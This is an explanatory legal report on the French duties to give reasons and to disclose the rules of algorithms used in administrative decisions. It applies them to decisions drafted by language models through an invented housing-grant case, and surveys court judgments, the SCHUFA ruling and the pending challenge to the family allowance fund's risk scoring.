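# Explanation duties for administrative decisions drafted by language models

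## Administrative decisions, the two kinds of explanation, and machine drafting

A French public authority that rules on a person's rights, for example by granting a building permit or refusing a benefit, may have two legal duties to explain its decision. It must give written reasons for many decisions that go against the person. If the decision is based on an algorithm, it must also say so and, on request, disclose the rules the algorithm applied. Parliament created this second duty in 2016. Language models, which are programs that generate text in response to written instructions, can now summarise a case file, propose an outcome and write the letter announcing it. It is uncertain how far an authority that uses them can still perform either duty.

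The Code des relations entre le public et l'administration (the Code) governs dealings between public bodies and the people they serve. Its article L. 200-1, quoted in *Le déroulement de la procédure administrative juridictionnelle* (2017), sorts the binding acts of public authorities into regulatory decisions, individual decisions and those that are neither. An individual administrative decision settles the rights of named persons, however many there are. A decree on the status of the mayor of Paris is regulatory although only one person holds the office, as *Application des actes administratifs unilatéraux* (2019) points out, while an act that appoints several dozen named examiners is individual. *Les algorithmes publics*, a guide for agencies from Etalab, the French state's data department, counts companies and associations as persons too. According to the guide, an online service that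 points jobseekers towards firms likely to recruit does not produce a decision about anyone, whereas software that ranks emergency medical calls by urgency contributes to one.

"Algorithm" has a wide meaning in this field. The Défenseur des droits' *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024) defines it as a finite and unambiguous series of steps that leads from inputs to a result, and gives the example of a spreadsheet that works out entitlement to a benefit. For Etalab, even a scoring grid on paper can qualify. French statutes do not define an automated administrative decision (Lanna, *France*, 2026), but the practice is old and widespread. Family allowances, unemployment benefit, airport border gates and university admissions all involve algorithms.

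### Reasons and rules

The statement of reasons explains why the outcome is justified. Under the provisions of the Code reprinted in Guillaumin's *L'édiction des actes administratifs unilatéraux*, it must be in writing and set out the considerations of law and fact on which the decision rests. The Code lists the unfavourable decisions that need one, including sanctions, police measures, the withdrawal of a decision that created rights, and the refusal of a benefit to which everyone who meets the legal conditions is entitled. No item on the list depends on who or what drafted the text.

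In *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Pesch (2025) draws mainly on European Union law and names two main purposes for requiring reasons: the person learns why they lost, and a court can review the decision. Pesch adds that having to write reasons also makes the decision-maker examine the case carefully, a side effect that matters a good deal for machine drafting.

Rules disclosure, by contrast, explains how the algorithm worked and what it did with the person's data. It applies when an algorithm is used, whatever the outcome, so a person who receives exactly the benefit they asked for can still request the rules behind the amount. The decision includes an explicit notice that an algorithm was involved (article L. 311-3-1 of the Code), but the person receives the details only if they ask.

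An authority can satisfy one duty and fail the other. A refusal may cite the right article and the right facts without mentioning the software that selected them. An agency may also publish its full formula but send an applicant only a one-line message that they are not entitled to the payment. In *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, Ferrari Zumbini put a similar test case to lawyers from several countries. In nearly all the legal systems compared, such a message is unlawful because it gives no reasons.

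The two duties are confused partly because serious sources connect them. The Défenseur des droits traces the right to information about algorithms partly to the older duty to give reasons. Ferrari Zumbini discusses transparency and reasons under separate headings, but argues that in automated administration giving reasons is becoming more like transparency, since it matters more that the person and the court can follow the process behind a decision than what the paragraph in the letter says. That may well describe the international trend, but for French law it is safer to keep the duties apart, because they have different triggers and contents, and because language models create different problems for each. A model easily produces fluent reasons, but it is much harder to state the rules by which it arrived at them.

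The Défenseur uses "explain" to mean making a result understandable, and "justify" to mean making it acceptable by pointing to something outside the system, such as a statute or a policy aim. In these terms, a statement of reasons is mostly justification, and disclosure of the rules is mostly explanation.

### The institutions

Five French bodies have shaped the law on these duties or watch over parts of it:

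- The Conseil d'État is the highest administrative court and also advises the government on the legality of its bills.
- The Conseil constitutionnel rules on whether statutes respect the Constitution.
- The CNIL enforces data protection law, in public bodies and private firms alike.
- The CADA gives opinions, which do not bind the authority, when someone cannot obtain an administrative document.
- The Défenseur des droits is an ombudsman who investigates complaints from users of public services and publishes recommendations.

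Someone who wants a decision overturned usually goes first to one of 42 administrative tribunals rather than to any of the five. In most cases the applicant doesn't need a lawyer, and the tribunal can annul the decision or order the authority to act. The Conseil d'État puts the average wait for a ruling at seven to eleven months. An applicant who is behind with the rent will want to know before filing whether the case is worth bringing, and can judge that only from the letter and whatever the agency discloses.

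### From a calculator to a drafting model

France's tax administration computes income tax for 37 million households without human intervention, by Etalab's count. Its software is elaborate, but people wrote every instruction in it. Under an invented tax of 11 percent on annual income above 12,000 euros, someone who earns 20,000 owes 11 percent of 8,000, or 880 euros. The rule fits in one sentence, and anyone can use it to check the bill by hand or work out the tax on an income of 19,000. The reasons for the bill are nearly the same as the rules of the algorithm, because the program does little more than restate the tax code in another notation.

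A drafting model, meaning a language model that writes all or part of a decision or of the material behind it, is built differently. As Pesch describes it, developers start with a network of numerical parameters (weights) set to random values. They split a very large body of text into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters), have the network predict missing tokens, and adjust the weights after each error. They then train the model further on pairs of questions and answers or on human ratings of its replies. An agency can continue the training on its own past decisions. The resulting weights encode statistical patterns in text, and nobody has written a rule about housing grants into them.

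The model usually receives the law and the facts of a case after training, in the prompt, which contains the instructions and documents it is given before it writes. An agency's software can assemble the prompt automatically by inserting the applicant's file, searching a database for relevant circulars and earlier decisions, and adding the passages it finds. The model's weights don't change during this process, so two applicants whose cases run through the same model get different letters only because their prompts differ or because of chance.

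Chance comes in because the model writes one token at a time. For every token that could come next it computes a score, *z*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how often less likely tokens come up. Suppose a draft has reached the words "The arrears are" and only two continuations are possible, "attributable" with a score of 2 and "not" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "attributable" has a probability of 73 percent and "not" 27 percent. At 0.5 the probabilities are 88 and 12 percent, and at 2 they are 62 and 38 percent. The rest of the sentence follows from the word drawn, and very likely the rest of the letter does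 too.

The random draw rarely matters when one token scores far higher than the others, but in close cases two runs on the same file can end in opposite outcomes. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always choose the highest-scoring token, which removes the random draw but not every source of variation. Rounding differences in the parallel arithmetic can still change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher, the supplier may replace the model with a newer version, and the search may return different passages later.

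A language model is still an algorithm in the Défenseur's sense, and a programmer could print out its steps, but they would be instructions for multiplying very large tables of numbers, with no reference to rent. Pesch concludes that nobody can trace with certainty how a particular input led to a particular output. According to Ferrari Zumbini, this changes legal method. A traditional decision moves from the rule through the facts to the conclusion, whereas with machine learning the conclusion comes first, and the authority and the court then reconstruct what could support it. Many current models do write a reasoning trace, an intermediate text that precedes the answer and looks like an argument leading to it. Separate proof is needed that such a text is faithful, meaning that it names the factors that actually produced the output.

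When a model works as a drafting agent, its output may include, besides prose, requests in a fixed format to open a document, search the circulars for a phrase or query the income register. Surrounding software carries out each request and appends the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there, perhaps for dozens of rounds. The model samples these requests token by token, as it does its prose, so it may open the letter from a former employer on one run and not on the next. Anyone who wants to know why the outcome differed has to know what the agent looked at as well as what it wrote.

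French authorities designed most of their existing algorithms in-house, as Lanna reports of the tax, family allowance and university admission systems, so they hold the rules that the law requires them to disclose. An authority that builds on a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini holds its own prompt and documents, but the supplier generally keeps the weights and the details of the training.

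### Ms B. and the four arrangements

This report uses an invented case from here on. Ms B. applies to a public agency for an emergency housing grant. Applicants are entitled to the grant if they have a monthly income of at most 1,400 euros and rent arrears that are not their own fault. Ms B. earns 1,350 euros a month. She fell three months behind on her rent after resigning from a better-paid job, and a letter in her file shows that her employer had just moved her to night shifts. The agency refuses the grant because it considers people who resign responsible for the consequences. The refusal requires a statement of reasons because it is an individual administrative decision and the grant is due to anyone who qualifies.

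The first condition is numerical, so a calculator can apply it. The second is evaluative, because someone has to judge what "fault" covers and whether a resignation under these circumstances qualifies. The agency could use a language model for this work in four ways.

| Arrangement | What the model does | Who or what settles the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | Words the letter | Rule-based software |
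| B | Summarises the file | An official |
| C | Proposes the outcome and writes the reasons | An official, by signing |
| D | Investigates, decides and writes, as an agent | The agent alone |

Arrangement A is probably the safest for the income test. The second condition is harder, because the software can apply it only after somebody has turned it into a rule, for instance that any resignation in the past six months counts as fault. Ferrari Zumbini observes that automation thus moves discretion from the official who handles the case to the people who design the system. Ms B. could at least obtain such a rule and challenge it as too crude. There is also a smaller risk that the model's letter gives a ground the software never applied.

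Arrangement B is close to what French officials already have. The state's digital directorate has been developing Albert, a generative assistant, since June 2023, and the Défenseur des droits reported in 2024 that it helped staff answer users, look up regulations and write summaries. In Ms B.'s case, the official personally forms a view and writes the reasons. But if the summary includes the resignation and omits the employer's letter, that view rests on a selection the official did not make and may not notice.

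Pesch works through a building-permit example close to C. The model drafts a complete decision and its explanation from the application, and an official checks the draft, then issues it unchanged, amends it or decides differently. Pesch also describes a variant in which a separate component fixes the outcome and the model only writes the text, which is A with an official added at the end. Both save time because the official assesses a finished text instead of building a decision from the file. How thorough that assessment is matters a great deal to Ms B., but the letter will read the same either way.

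In D, the agent retrieves Ms B.'s income, searches the circulars on fault, writes the refusal and sends it to her before anyone at the agency has read anything. French law permits decisions without human involvement only under certain conditions. One is control of the processing, which requires the authority to master its algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain them.

Ferrari Zumbini proposes sorting administrative decisions into human, automated and hybrid ones. B and C would both be hybrid. The finer division is worth keeping because it separates B, where a person worked out whether Ms B. was at fault, from C, where perhaps no person did.

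Better models alone will not remove the problem. In 2025, Pesch treated it as an open question whether language models could handle legal reasoning well enough for such work. Even if they can, and a careful official would also have refused Ms B., she is still entitled to know that an algorithm was involved, what rules it applied to her, and the legal and factual grounds for the refusal, and the agency must be able to tell her. Which of these duties can the agency meet under each arrangement?

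## The French right to know the rules behind an algorithmic decision

Four articles of the Code, a 2017 decree and article 47 of the Data Protection Act (the *loi Informatique et libertés* of 1978) determine what the agency must tell Ms B. about its algorithm. These texts bind the state, local authorities, other public bodies, and private bodies with a public service mission. Etalab reads the Code's duties as applying even when software only helps an official decide. Its guide gives real examples, including the transfer of primary school teachers, the ranking of applications for social housing, and the allocation of crèche places for civil servants in the Pays de la Loire.

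### Notice first, rules on request

Article L. 311-3-1 of the Code applies to decisions taken "sur le fondement" (on the basis) of an algorithm. It requires an explicit notice to the person concerned, who can request the rules that define the processing and the main characteristics of its implementation. The courts have to decide how large a part an algorithm must play to count as a basis.

The Premier ministre's *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* added the details in two further articles. Under R. 311-3-1-1, the notice must give the purpose of the algorithm, remind the person of the right to obtain the rules, and explain how to use that right and, if necessary, how to go to the CADA. The *Fiche pratique : l'obligation de mention explicite* (2020), from the state's open data platform, data.gouv.fr, offers agencies a template. The template first states that the authority's decision was based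 on algorithmic processing, then leaves a blank for the purpose, with "calculating the amount of tax due" as the sample entry. It then gives a link to the published rules, the office to contact and the time limits. If the authority has not replied within a month of receiving the request, the person has two months to refer the matter to the CADA. According to the same guidance, the notice must appear online and on the document that announces the decision.

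A notice of this kind states that an algorithm was used and for what purpose, but not how much it contributed. On a tax bill, the purpose makes the contribution fairly obvious. On Ms B.'s refusal, an entry such as "to help examine applications for the housing grant" would be accurate whether the model summarised her file or proposed the refusal and wrote the reasons, so she has to ask to find out which it did.

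The second article, R. 311-3-1-2, sets out what she can then obtain, in an intelligible form and subject to secrets protected by law:

1. the degree and manner of the algorithm's contribution to the decision;
2. the data processed and their sources;
3. the parameters of the processing and, where relevant, their weighting, as applied to her situation;
4. the operations carried out.

This list goes further than the statute, because its third item requires the authority to show the parameters as it applied them to the person concerned. Article L. 311-3-1 mentions only rules and main characteristics, so an authority could perhaps have satisfied the article alone with one general description for everybody.

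### Publication, source code and secrets

Two other duties benefit people who have received no decision. Under L. 312-1-3, authorities must publish online the rules of the main algorithms on which they base individual decisions. According to Etalab, this duty applies only to administrations with more than 50 full-time equivalent staff and to local authorities with more than 3,500 inhabitants. The thresholds don't affect the other duties. A village of 2,000 people that awards crèche places with a spreadsheet need not publish its formula, but it must still give each family a notice and, on request, the four items. In practice, publication begins with a list, and data.gouv.fr's *Fiche pratique : l'inventaire des principaux traitements algorithmiques* describes the duty as drawing up an inventory of the main algorithms and their rules.

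Article L. 300-2 concerns source code, the program as its developers wrote it. According to *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025), the 2016 Act confirmed that code used by an authority can count as an administrative document, which people may request subject to the usual exceptions. The code may be very useful to an expert who wants to test a system, but it is the same for everyone and contains no individual files, so it will not show a claimant which income figure the agency used.

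Point 2 of article L. 311-5 lists the exceptions, which protect, among other things, the government's deliberations, national defence, foreign policy, public security, the security of information systems, and the detection and prevention of offences. L. 311-3-1 begins with a reference to this list, so where one of these secrets is protected, the administration doesn't have to give the notice or disclose the rules. Etalab gives the example of the software that the tax administration uses to target fraud audits. A taxpayer selected by the software has no right under the Code to learn that it exists or what raised suspicion. University admissions have a separate exemption, based on the secrecy of deliberations.

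| Duty | Trigger | Recipient | Sanction or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit notice (L. 311-3-1, R. 311-3-1-1) | Individual decision based on an algorithm | The person concerned, without asking | Nullity, but only for fully automated decisions |
| Rules disclosure (L. 311-3-1, R. 311-3-1-2) | The same, plus a request | The person concerned | CADA, then the administrative tribunal |
| Online publication (L. 312-1-3) | Main algorithms behind individual decisions, above the size thresholds | Everyone | None in the article itself |
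| Source code (L. 300-2) | A request | Anyone | CADA, then the administrative tribunal |

### A tax bill, item by item

The invented tax of 11 percent on annual income above 12,000 euros shows how the duties work when the algorithm is a calculator. Mr K. receives a bill for 880 euros that no official has looked at. He expected to pay less. The notice at the bottom tells him where to write, and he asks for the rules and how the tax office applied them to him. A complete reply would contain the following:

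| Item in the decree | What Mr K. receives |
|---|---|
| Degree and manner of contribution | The software calculated the whole amount and issued the bill. No official took part. |
| Data and sources | Salary of 18,500 euros, from the employer's annual declaration. Bonus of 1,500 euros, from a separate declaration by the same employer. |
| Parameters and weighting | Threshold of 12,000 euros, rate of 11 percent. No weighting. |
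| Operations | 18,500 + 1,500 = 20,000; 20,000 − 12,000 = 8,000; 8,000 × 0.11 = 880. |

Mr K. received a bonus of 1,500 euros, but his payslips show that the 18,500 already includes it, so his employer declared it twice. The correct bill is 11 percent of 6,500, or 715 euros, and he has overpaid by 165. He could find this out from the second row of the table and his payslips, without a lawyer or programmer. If the office had told him only that his income was 20,000, he would have known that something was wrong but not whom to ask for a correction.

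Mr K. can also use the third row to check whether the software applies the right law. If the tax act put the threshold at 12,500 euros, he could prove the error by comparing the reply with the act. He could do this from the published rules without making a request, since the threshold and the rate are the same for every taxpayer, though those rules would not have revealed the double bonus.

Many public algorithms use scores, and there the weighting matters. Suppose an authority awards crèche places by points, with a mark for low income counting for 60 percent and a mark for time on the waiting list for 40 percent. A family with 50 for income and 80 for waiting gets

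$$0.6 \times 50 + 0.4 \times 80 = 62$$

points. With the two percentages reversed, it would get 68. A reply that named the criteria but left out the percentages would not let the parents work out either figure, which is presumably why the decree mentions weighting expressly. The decree does not, however, expressly include the score of the last family admitted. The parents may therefore learn exactly how the authority arrived at 62 and still not know how close they came to a place.

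Both replies are short because the threshold, the rate and the percentages were fixed in advance, so the authority only has to look them up and put the person's figures next to them. A family allowance would work in much the same way, though an agency that can explain a calculation may not tell people about the algorithm. Paula Forteza, a member of the National Assembly, asked the minister for solidarity and health how the national family allowance fund was applying the notice duty. She submitted this written question, *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, after the sanction for omitting a notice had taken effect.

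### From "reasoning" to "rules"

France had a broader right on paper in 1978. Article 3 of the original Data Protection Act, as quoted by Ducros and colleagues, entitled everyone to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing whose results were invoked against them. The article was nearly abandoned around 1990, and Ducros and colleagues hold the CNIL largely responsible.

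Article 39 of the same Act contained a narrower right. It let a natural person question whoever was responsible for processing personal data, and obtain the information needed to know and contest the "logic" behind a decision with legal effects. The same phrase remains in article 119 of the current Act, for processing that concerns state security and defence. The later duties in the Code are broader, since companies can also use them and the algorithm need not process personal data. But article L. 311-3-1 omits the word "contest". A person who obtains the rules and disagrees with them has to use the ordinary remedies against the decision itself.

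The change from "reasoning" to "rules" suited the systems the state was using. In a reply to a senator (Sénat, *Régulation des algorithmes*, 2022 copy), the government maintained that public algorithms put the rules enacted by legislators into computer code. That is a fair description of the tax calculator, but not of a language model that drafts decisions.

Another government reply, published by the Assemblée nationale, traces the 2016 provisions to a study by the Conseil d'État, which had recommended informing people about the personal data an algorithm used and the general reasoning it followed. The government's bill provided only for disclosure on request. On 3 January 2016, Tardy (2016) objected in *Amendement n° CL11* that people do not necessarily know an algorithm was behind a decision, so they might not know to ask. Two days later, Martin-Lalande, Daubresse and colleagues (2016)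 proposed in *Amendement n° CL115* that the authority state in the decision itself that it had used an algorithm. As drafted, their text would have replaced disclosure of the rules instead of adding to it. The sponsors withdrew both amendments.

Ducros and colleagues report that the Senate then added the notice, against the government's opinion, so that the right of access would not remain "virtual". A joint committee of the two houses kept it. The committee's text, which the law firm Lexing (2016) put online, already contains both the notice and disclosure on request. It became law on 7 October 2016 as part of the Digital Republic Act (*loi pour une République numérique*).

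Deputies had also argued over whether the new right might displace the old one. Tardy's *Amendement n° CL12* (2016) would have expressly preserved article 39, because the CNIL had observed that the article already gave people similar information. The Assembly rejected the amendment. The Défenseur des droits, in a report available from Vie publique, nevertheless treats data protection law and the Code as able to apply together. Mr K. could therefore rely on both, while a company with the same complaint would normally have only the Code.

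The decree that completed the system took effect on 1 September 2017. The official journal published it on 16 March 2017, and article 3, the operative provision, sets the effective date as the first day of the sixth month after the month of publication. The decree's introductory summary wrongly gives the date as the day after publication.

These duties still appear to apply as described. Ducros and colleagues updated their study in December 2025. In early 2026, Lanna listed notice, disclosure on request, online publication and access to source code as current obligations. Neither account mentions an amendment to the articles in 2025 or 2026.

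### Nullity for fully automated decisions

The 2016 Act provided no sanction for omitting the notice. Parliament returned to the subject in 2018, when it adapted French data protection law to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In February, Karamanli, Untermaier and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Amendement n° 19* that the rules be disclosed automatically, without people having to request them, but the Assembly refused.

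The Senate's version of the bill instead changed L. 311-3-1 itself, so that a missing notice would have voided any decision based on an algorithm, including one in which an official took part. In the Sénat's *Aperçu de l'amendement* (2022 copy), which explains the proposal, the rapporteur also saw no reason to exempt universities from the notice if their ranking algorithms accepted or rejected applications that no one had read.

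The government persuaded the Assembly to narrow the sanction by adopting the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 10* (2018). L. 311-3-1 covers every decision based on an algorithm, whereas article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. The government argued in the amendment that the notice could be a "substantial guarantee" only for solely automated decisions. The amendment therefore added nullity to the provision on fully automated decisions and left L. 311-3-1 unchanged. The rule is now in article 47 of the Data Protection Act and has applied since 1 July 2020.

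The distinction has some merit. If an official took part, someone at the agency had a chance to notice a mistake, and a person whose case nobody considered individually needs a warning more. But the notice is also meant to tell people something they would not otherwise know. Most taxpayers probably assume that a computer works out their bill. Someone who receives a reasoned letter signed by an official has much less reason to suspect software, yet under the 2018 Act the decision in that letter is not automatically void if the notice is missing.

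The sanction also applies only when the notice is missing. If an agency prints the notice but ignores every request for the rules, its decisions are not void under this provision. Nullity also does not settle whether the decision was correct. If Mr K.'s bill had lacked a notice, he could have had it set aside, but the provision would not stop the tax office from reissuing the bill with the notice added and the bonus still counted twice.

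Article 47 sets other conditions for a fully automated administrative decision. Lanna mentions a ban on using sensitive data, and a requirement to control the processing, on which the Conseil constitutionnel ruled in 2018.

Whether a refusal sent to Ms B. without a notice is void depends more on the arrangement than on the technology. Under A and D, no official takes part in the individual decision, so the refusal is void whether rule-based software or an agent produced it. Under B and C, it is not automatically void, provided that the official's part counts as real involvement. An agency worried about forgetting notices can therefore remove the risk that its decisions will be void by having someone sign them.

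### What happens when people ask

In 2023, researchers and students at the university in Créteil, near Paris, tested these rights in practice. According to Ducros and colleagues, the team picked 14 algorithms, ranging in complexity from the one in a metro turnstile to one that estimates the risk of tax fraud, and sent requests under data protection law, L. 311-3-1, L. 300-2 or a combination of them. Only six requests received a reply on the substance, and five of those replies were negative. The exception was Pôle emploi, the public employment service, which handed over the source code of a tool for prioritising jobseekers' emails.

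Fourteen requests are too few to estimate a compliance rate, and some went to private firms, which the Code does not bind unless they perform a public service. The fraud tool may well have been exempt. Still, eight requests received no substantive answer, which is a poor result, and the only successful one produced computer code rather than an explanation of how an algorithm had been applied to a person.

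Very few people take the matter to court. Between June 2022 and August 2024, Ducros and colleagues found only two relevant judgments of administrative tribunals on access to source code. One obstacle is that applicants must go to the CADA before suing. Its past opinions would help them judge whether a case is worth pursuing, but the research team couldn't study these systematically because the CADA had no satisfactory software for anonymising them and too few staff to do it by hand. Noé Wagener, one of the researchers, therefore asked the CADA for an opinion on its own refusal to release them. In January 2024 the CADA gave itself a year to hand over the older ones, but it missed the deadline.

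## When a decision counts as based on an algorithm

Most claimants who invoke article L. 311-3-1 in court want to avoid repaying a benefit. They hardly ever seek the rules of an algorithm. They argue that the repayment demand is unlawful because it lacks the explicit notice, an argument that can succeed only if an algorithm was a basis for the demand. The Code doesn't define "sur le fondement de", so the administrative courts have had to decide what the phrase covers.

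To find out how they did so, Ducros and colleagues searched the courts' open database for the article's number and removed by hand the judgments that cited an article with the same number in another code. This left 163 judgments from June 2022 to August 2024. The collection is probably incomplete, because the database has gaps and its search engine and monthly downloads return slightly different sets of judgments. Even so, an average of six judgments a month is very few for a country that automates so much. The monthly number stayed roughly level over the period.

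### One success in 163 judgments

Of the 163 judgments, 161 concern social benefits. Typically, a local family allowance fund or a *département* decides that it has paid someone too much housing benefit or minimum income (RSA) and demands the money back. The claimant suspects that an algorithm picked them out for a check.

In about 90 percent of the cases the claimant had the same lawyer, Pierre-Henry Desfarges, who trained in internet law before specialising in benefits. Desfarges told the researchers that a personal interest in digital law had brought the article into these disputes. The concentration of cases on benefits is therefore poor evidence of where French authorities use algorithms. It also means the courts have mostly answered one argument about one kind of decision. Ducros and colleagues report no judgment about a text drafted by a language model.

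The argument failed in all but one case. According to the study's table of outcomes, the court still annulled all or part of the decision on some other ground in about two-fifths of cases, and those claimants had no reason to keep arguing about the notice. Claimants who lost had no ordinary appeal. They could only take a point of law to the Conseil d'État, where legal aid is hard to get, and almost nobody did. The highest court has therefore had few occasions to say what "basis" means.

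The exception is a judgment of 6 December 2022 by the Cergy-Pontoise administrative tribunal on a demand to repay housing benefit. The claimant said that the local fund had used an algorithm, and the fund did not deny it. A sworn inspector had investigated the case, but the tribunal held that an investigation does not by its nature rule out also using an algorithm to determine what a person is entitled to or owes. Because the demand carried no notice, the tribunal annulled it for a defect of form.

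### Selecting a person and deciding what they owe

The other tribunals nearly always treated the algorithm as separate from the decision. They accepted that software may have selected the claimant for a check, but an inspector then examined the file or opened an inquiry, and the fund demanded repayment because of the inspector's findings. In one Paris case, an official of the fund interviewed the claimant in November 2020 and concluded that he did not live permanently in France. The tribunal held that the demand followed from this inquiry, not from an algorithm, so the article did not apply.

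Ducros and colleagues object that the courts are splitting a single administrative process in two, since without the algorithm there would have been no check and so no demand. That is true, but by the same reasoning an anonymous letter that set off a check would be the basis of a finding that the claimant lives abroad, and few people would call it that. The inspector's evidence would support the finding whatever had led the fund to check.

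The tribunals' reasoning has a different gap. They usually write that the demand rests on a sworn agent's check "and not" on an algorithm, which does not address how the debt was calculated. An inspector may establish that someone spent seven months abroad, but the family allowance fund must then work out how many euros to reclaim, presumably with software. The Cergy-Pontoise tribunal did address the calculation, since it referred to an algorithm that determines rights and obligations. Its judgment is therefore easier to reconcile with the others than the count of one against 162 suggests, because the tribunals that rejected the argument were mostly thinking of an algorithm that chose the claimant, not one that computed the debt.

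The courts also disagreed about how much an algorithm has to contribute. In eight judgments, they rejected the argument because an algorithm was not the "sole" basis for the decision, a reading that would limit the duty to fully automated decisions. In five, including one from the Conseil d'État, they described the article as covering decisions based on an algorithm "in whole or in part". Ducros and colleagues think the narrower wording comes from confusing the Code with article 47 of the Data Protection Act, which covers only fully automated decisions. The 2017 decree supports their view because it lets people ask how much the algorithm contributed, which would have little point if the answer were always 100 percent.

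In five judgments, claimants failed because they had not shown that an algorithm played a part in the decision. In January 2023, for example, the Cergy-Pontoise tribunal rejected the argument of a claimant who had offered no initial evidence of one. But claimants seldom have such evidence, because the missing notice they are complaining about is the document that would have told them an algorithm was used. Ducros and colleagues point out that the Conseil d'État's own judgments on evidence, from 2003 and 2012, do not allow a court to demand from one party evidence that only the other can hold.

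The tribunal in Toulouse took a different approach in two cases, adding that the claimants did not say they had asked the authority for the rules without success. Asking might not have helped them, since the Créteil team's own 14 requests brought six answers and one disclosure.

Appeal rules can also keep a court from examining whether an algorithm was used. Someone who disputes a decision on the RSA must first appeal to the president of the *département*, whose ruling replaces the original decision. The Montpellier tribunal therefore refused to consider whether the original decision was based on an algorithm. If the same procedure applied to Ms B.'s housing grant, a language model could write the first refusal, an official could uphold it on appeal without using the model, and she could challenge only the official's decision in court.

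The other obstacle is the kind of review the court carries out. On 7 December 2022, one day after its exceptional judgment, the Cergy-Pontoise tribunal explained that in disputes over entitlement to the RSA, where the authority is not reclaiming past payments, the court examines the claimant's rights itself rather than ruling on defects in the decision. If the same approach applied to the housing grant, a missing notice would not affect the outcome of Ms B.'s case, and perhaps even the nullity in article 47 would not help her. The court would decide directly whether her arrears were her fault, which might satisfy her, but she would still not have learned what the agency's model did with her file.

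### Whether a missing notice makes the decision unlawful

A claimant who proves that an algorithm was a partial basis for the decision must still persuade the court that the missing notice matters, because Article 47 attaches nullity only to fully automated decisions. In 37 judgments, the courts added that it does not matter, treating the notice as a formality that allows people to request the rules and has no bearing on the legality of the decision. Many stated, in a stock sentence, that the articles of the Code merely provide for communication to anyone who asks, which is true of the rules but not of the notice.

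French administrative courts annul a decision for breaching a formal requirement only when the requirement is substantial, such as the requirement to sign the decision or to give adequate reasons. Under the Conseil d'État's *Danthony* judgment of December 2011, a defect in the procedure leading up to a decision makes the decision unlawful only if it may have influenced the outcome or if it deprived the people concerned of a guarantee.

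A missing notice can hardly influence the outcome, because an agency adds the notice to a letter once it knows what the letter will say. A claimant would therefore have to argue that the notice is a guarantee. Claimants in Lille and Grenoble did so in 2022, but the tribunals answered that no algorithm had been a basis for the decisions, so they did not need to rule on that argument. The parliamentary debates can support either side. The Senate's worry about a merely "virtual" right suggests that the notice is a guarantee, whereas the government's argument in 2018 would limit the guarantee to fully automated decisions.

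Ducros and colleagues regard the 2018 reform as a step backwards for this reason. They think the 2016 article probably already allowed courts to annul a partly automated decision that lacked the notice. The government wrote nullity into article 47 alone, which made it look as though Parliament had meant partly automated decisions without the notice to stand.

They also suggest a way to avoid the *Danthony* test. Without the notice, people do not know that they can ask for the rules, and without the rules they do not really have the reasons for the decision. The court could then annul the decision for inadequate reasons, a defect the test does not cover. This argument treats disclosure of the rules as a statement of reasons adapted to algorithms. The Code gives little support for this, since it places the two duties in different books and only the disclosure of rules depends on a request,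 as Ducros and colleagues acknowledge.

The Cergy-Pontoise tribunal called the missing notice a defect of form and annulled the demand, without asking whether the omission had influenced the decision or deprived the recipient of a guarantee. This is defensible because *Danthony* concerns the steps before a decision, and the notice is part of the decision's text. But this is a single judgment from a tribunal of first instance, in a case where the fund conceded the facts, so it offers little support for a general rule.

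### When a score is itself the decision

The claimants in these cases tried to connect the score to the repayment demand. A claimant could also argue that the score is itself a decision, and European law offers some support for this.

Under article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions, with exceptions for contracts, consent and cases that the law authorises. The article applies if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan and gives lenders the figure. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA answered only in general terms and argued that the lender made the decision.

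The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this defence on 7 December 2023. It read "decision" broadly and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The EU Court was also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal would leave a gap in protection, because the agency could say that it decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

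The Défenseur des droits applied this reasoning to benefit checks in 2024, but Ducros and colleagues are more doubtful that it carries over. The judgment treated the score as a decision, but it did not treat the score and the refusal of credit as a single decision. A French court could follow the judgment and still hold that a claimant has received two decisions: a selection made by software, and a repayment demand made by an official after an inquiry. The selection would lack the notice, but the demand would stand. Ducros and colleagues suggest that claimants should perhaps challenge the selection itself, even if this means pressing the courts to broaden the notion of an individual administrative decision.

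A low SCHUFA score nearly always meant no loan, whereas a high risk score leads to a check, which may find nothing wrong. It is debatable whether the check alone affects a person as significantly as a refusal of credit, but it may well do so for someone living on the RSA who has to produce months of bank statements and receive an inspector at home.

### The family allowance case

A case before the Conseil d'État raises this question. The national family allowance fund (CNAF) gives each beneficiary household a risk score and uses the scores to direct the local funds' checks. Fifteen organisations asked its director to end the practice, and his silence amounted to a refusal on 16 September 2024. In their application, which Amnesty International (2024) published in English, they ask the Conseil d'État to annul the refusal.

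The case, number 498440, concerns the scoring system as a whole, so the organisations don't need to show that a score was the basis of any particular demand for money, which the individual claimants failed to show. Their main argument on automated decisions is that calculating the score is already a decision under article 22. They also argue that the system is disproportionate and discriminatory, citing, among other evidence, an internal CNAF study from 2025 that found certain groups of claimants over-represented among the highest scores.

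La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a brief that this digital rights association and the other claimants filed in early 2026, sets out both sides' positions on article 22. By the claimants' account, CNAF argues that only an administrative act, not a score, can be a decision, and that inspectors do not see the scores directly. The claimants reply that "decision" in the GDPR is a concept of EU law, which French categories cannot narrow. Inspectors receive lists sorted by score, even though they may not see the figures. According to the November 2025 minutes of CNAF's ethics committee, the funds check almost all the files in the top 1 percent, and far fewer further down.

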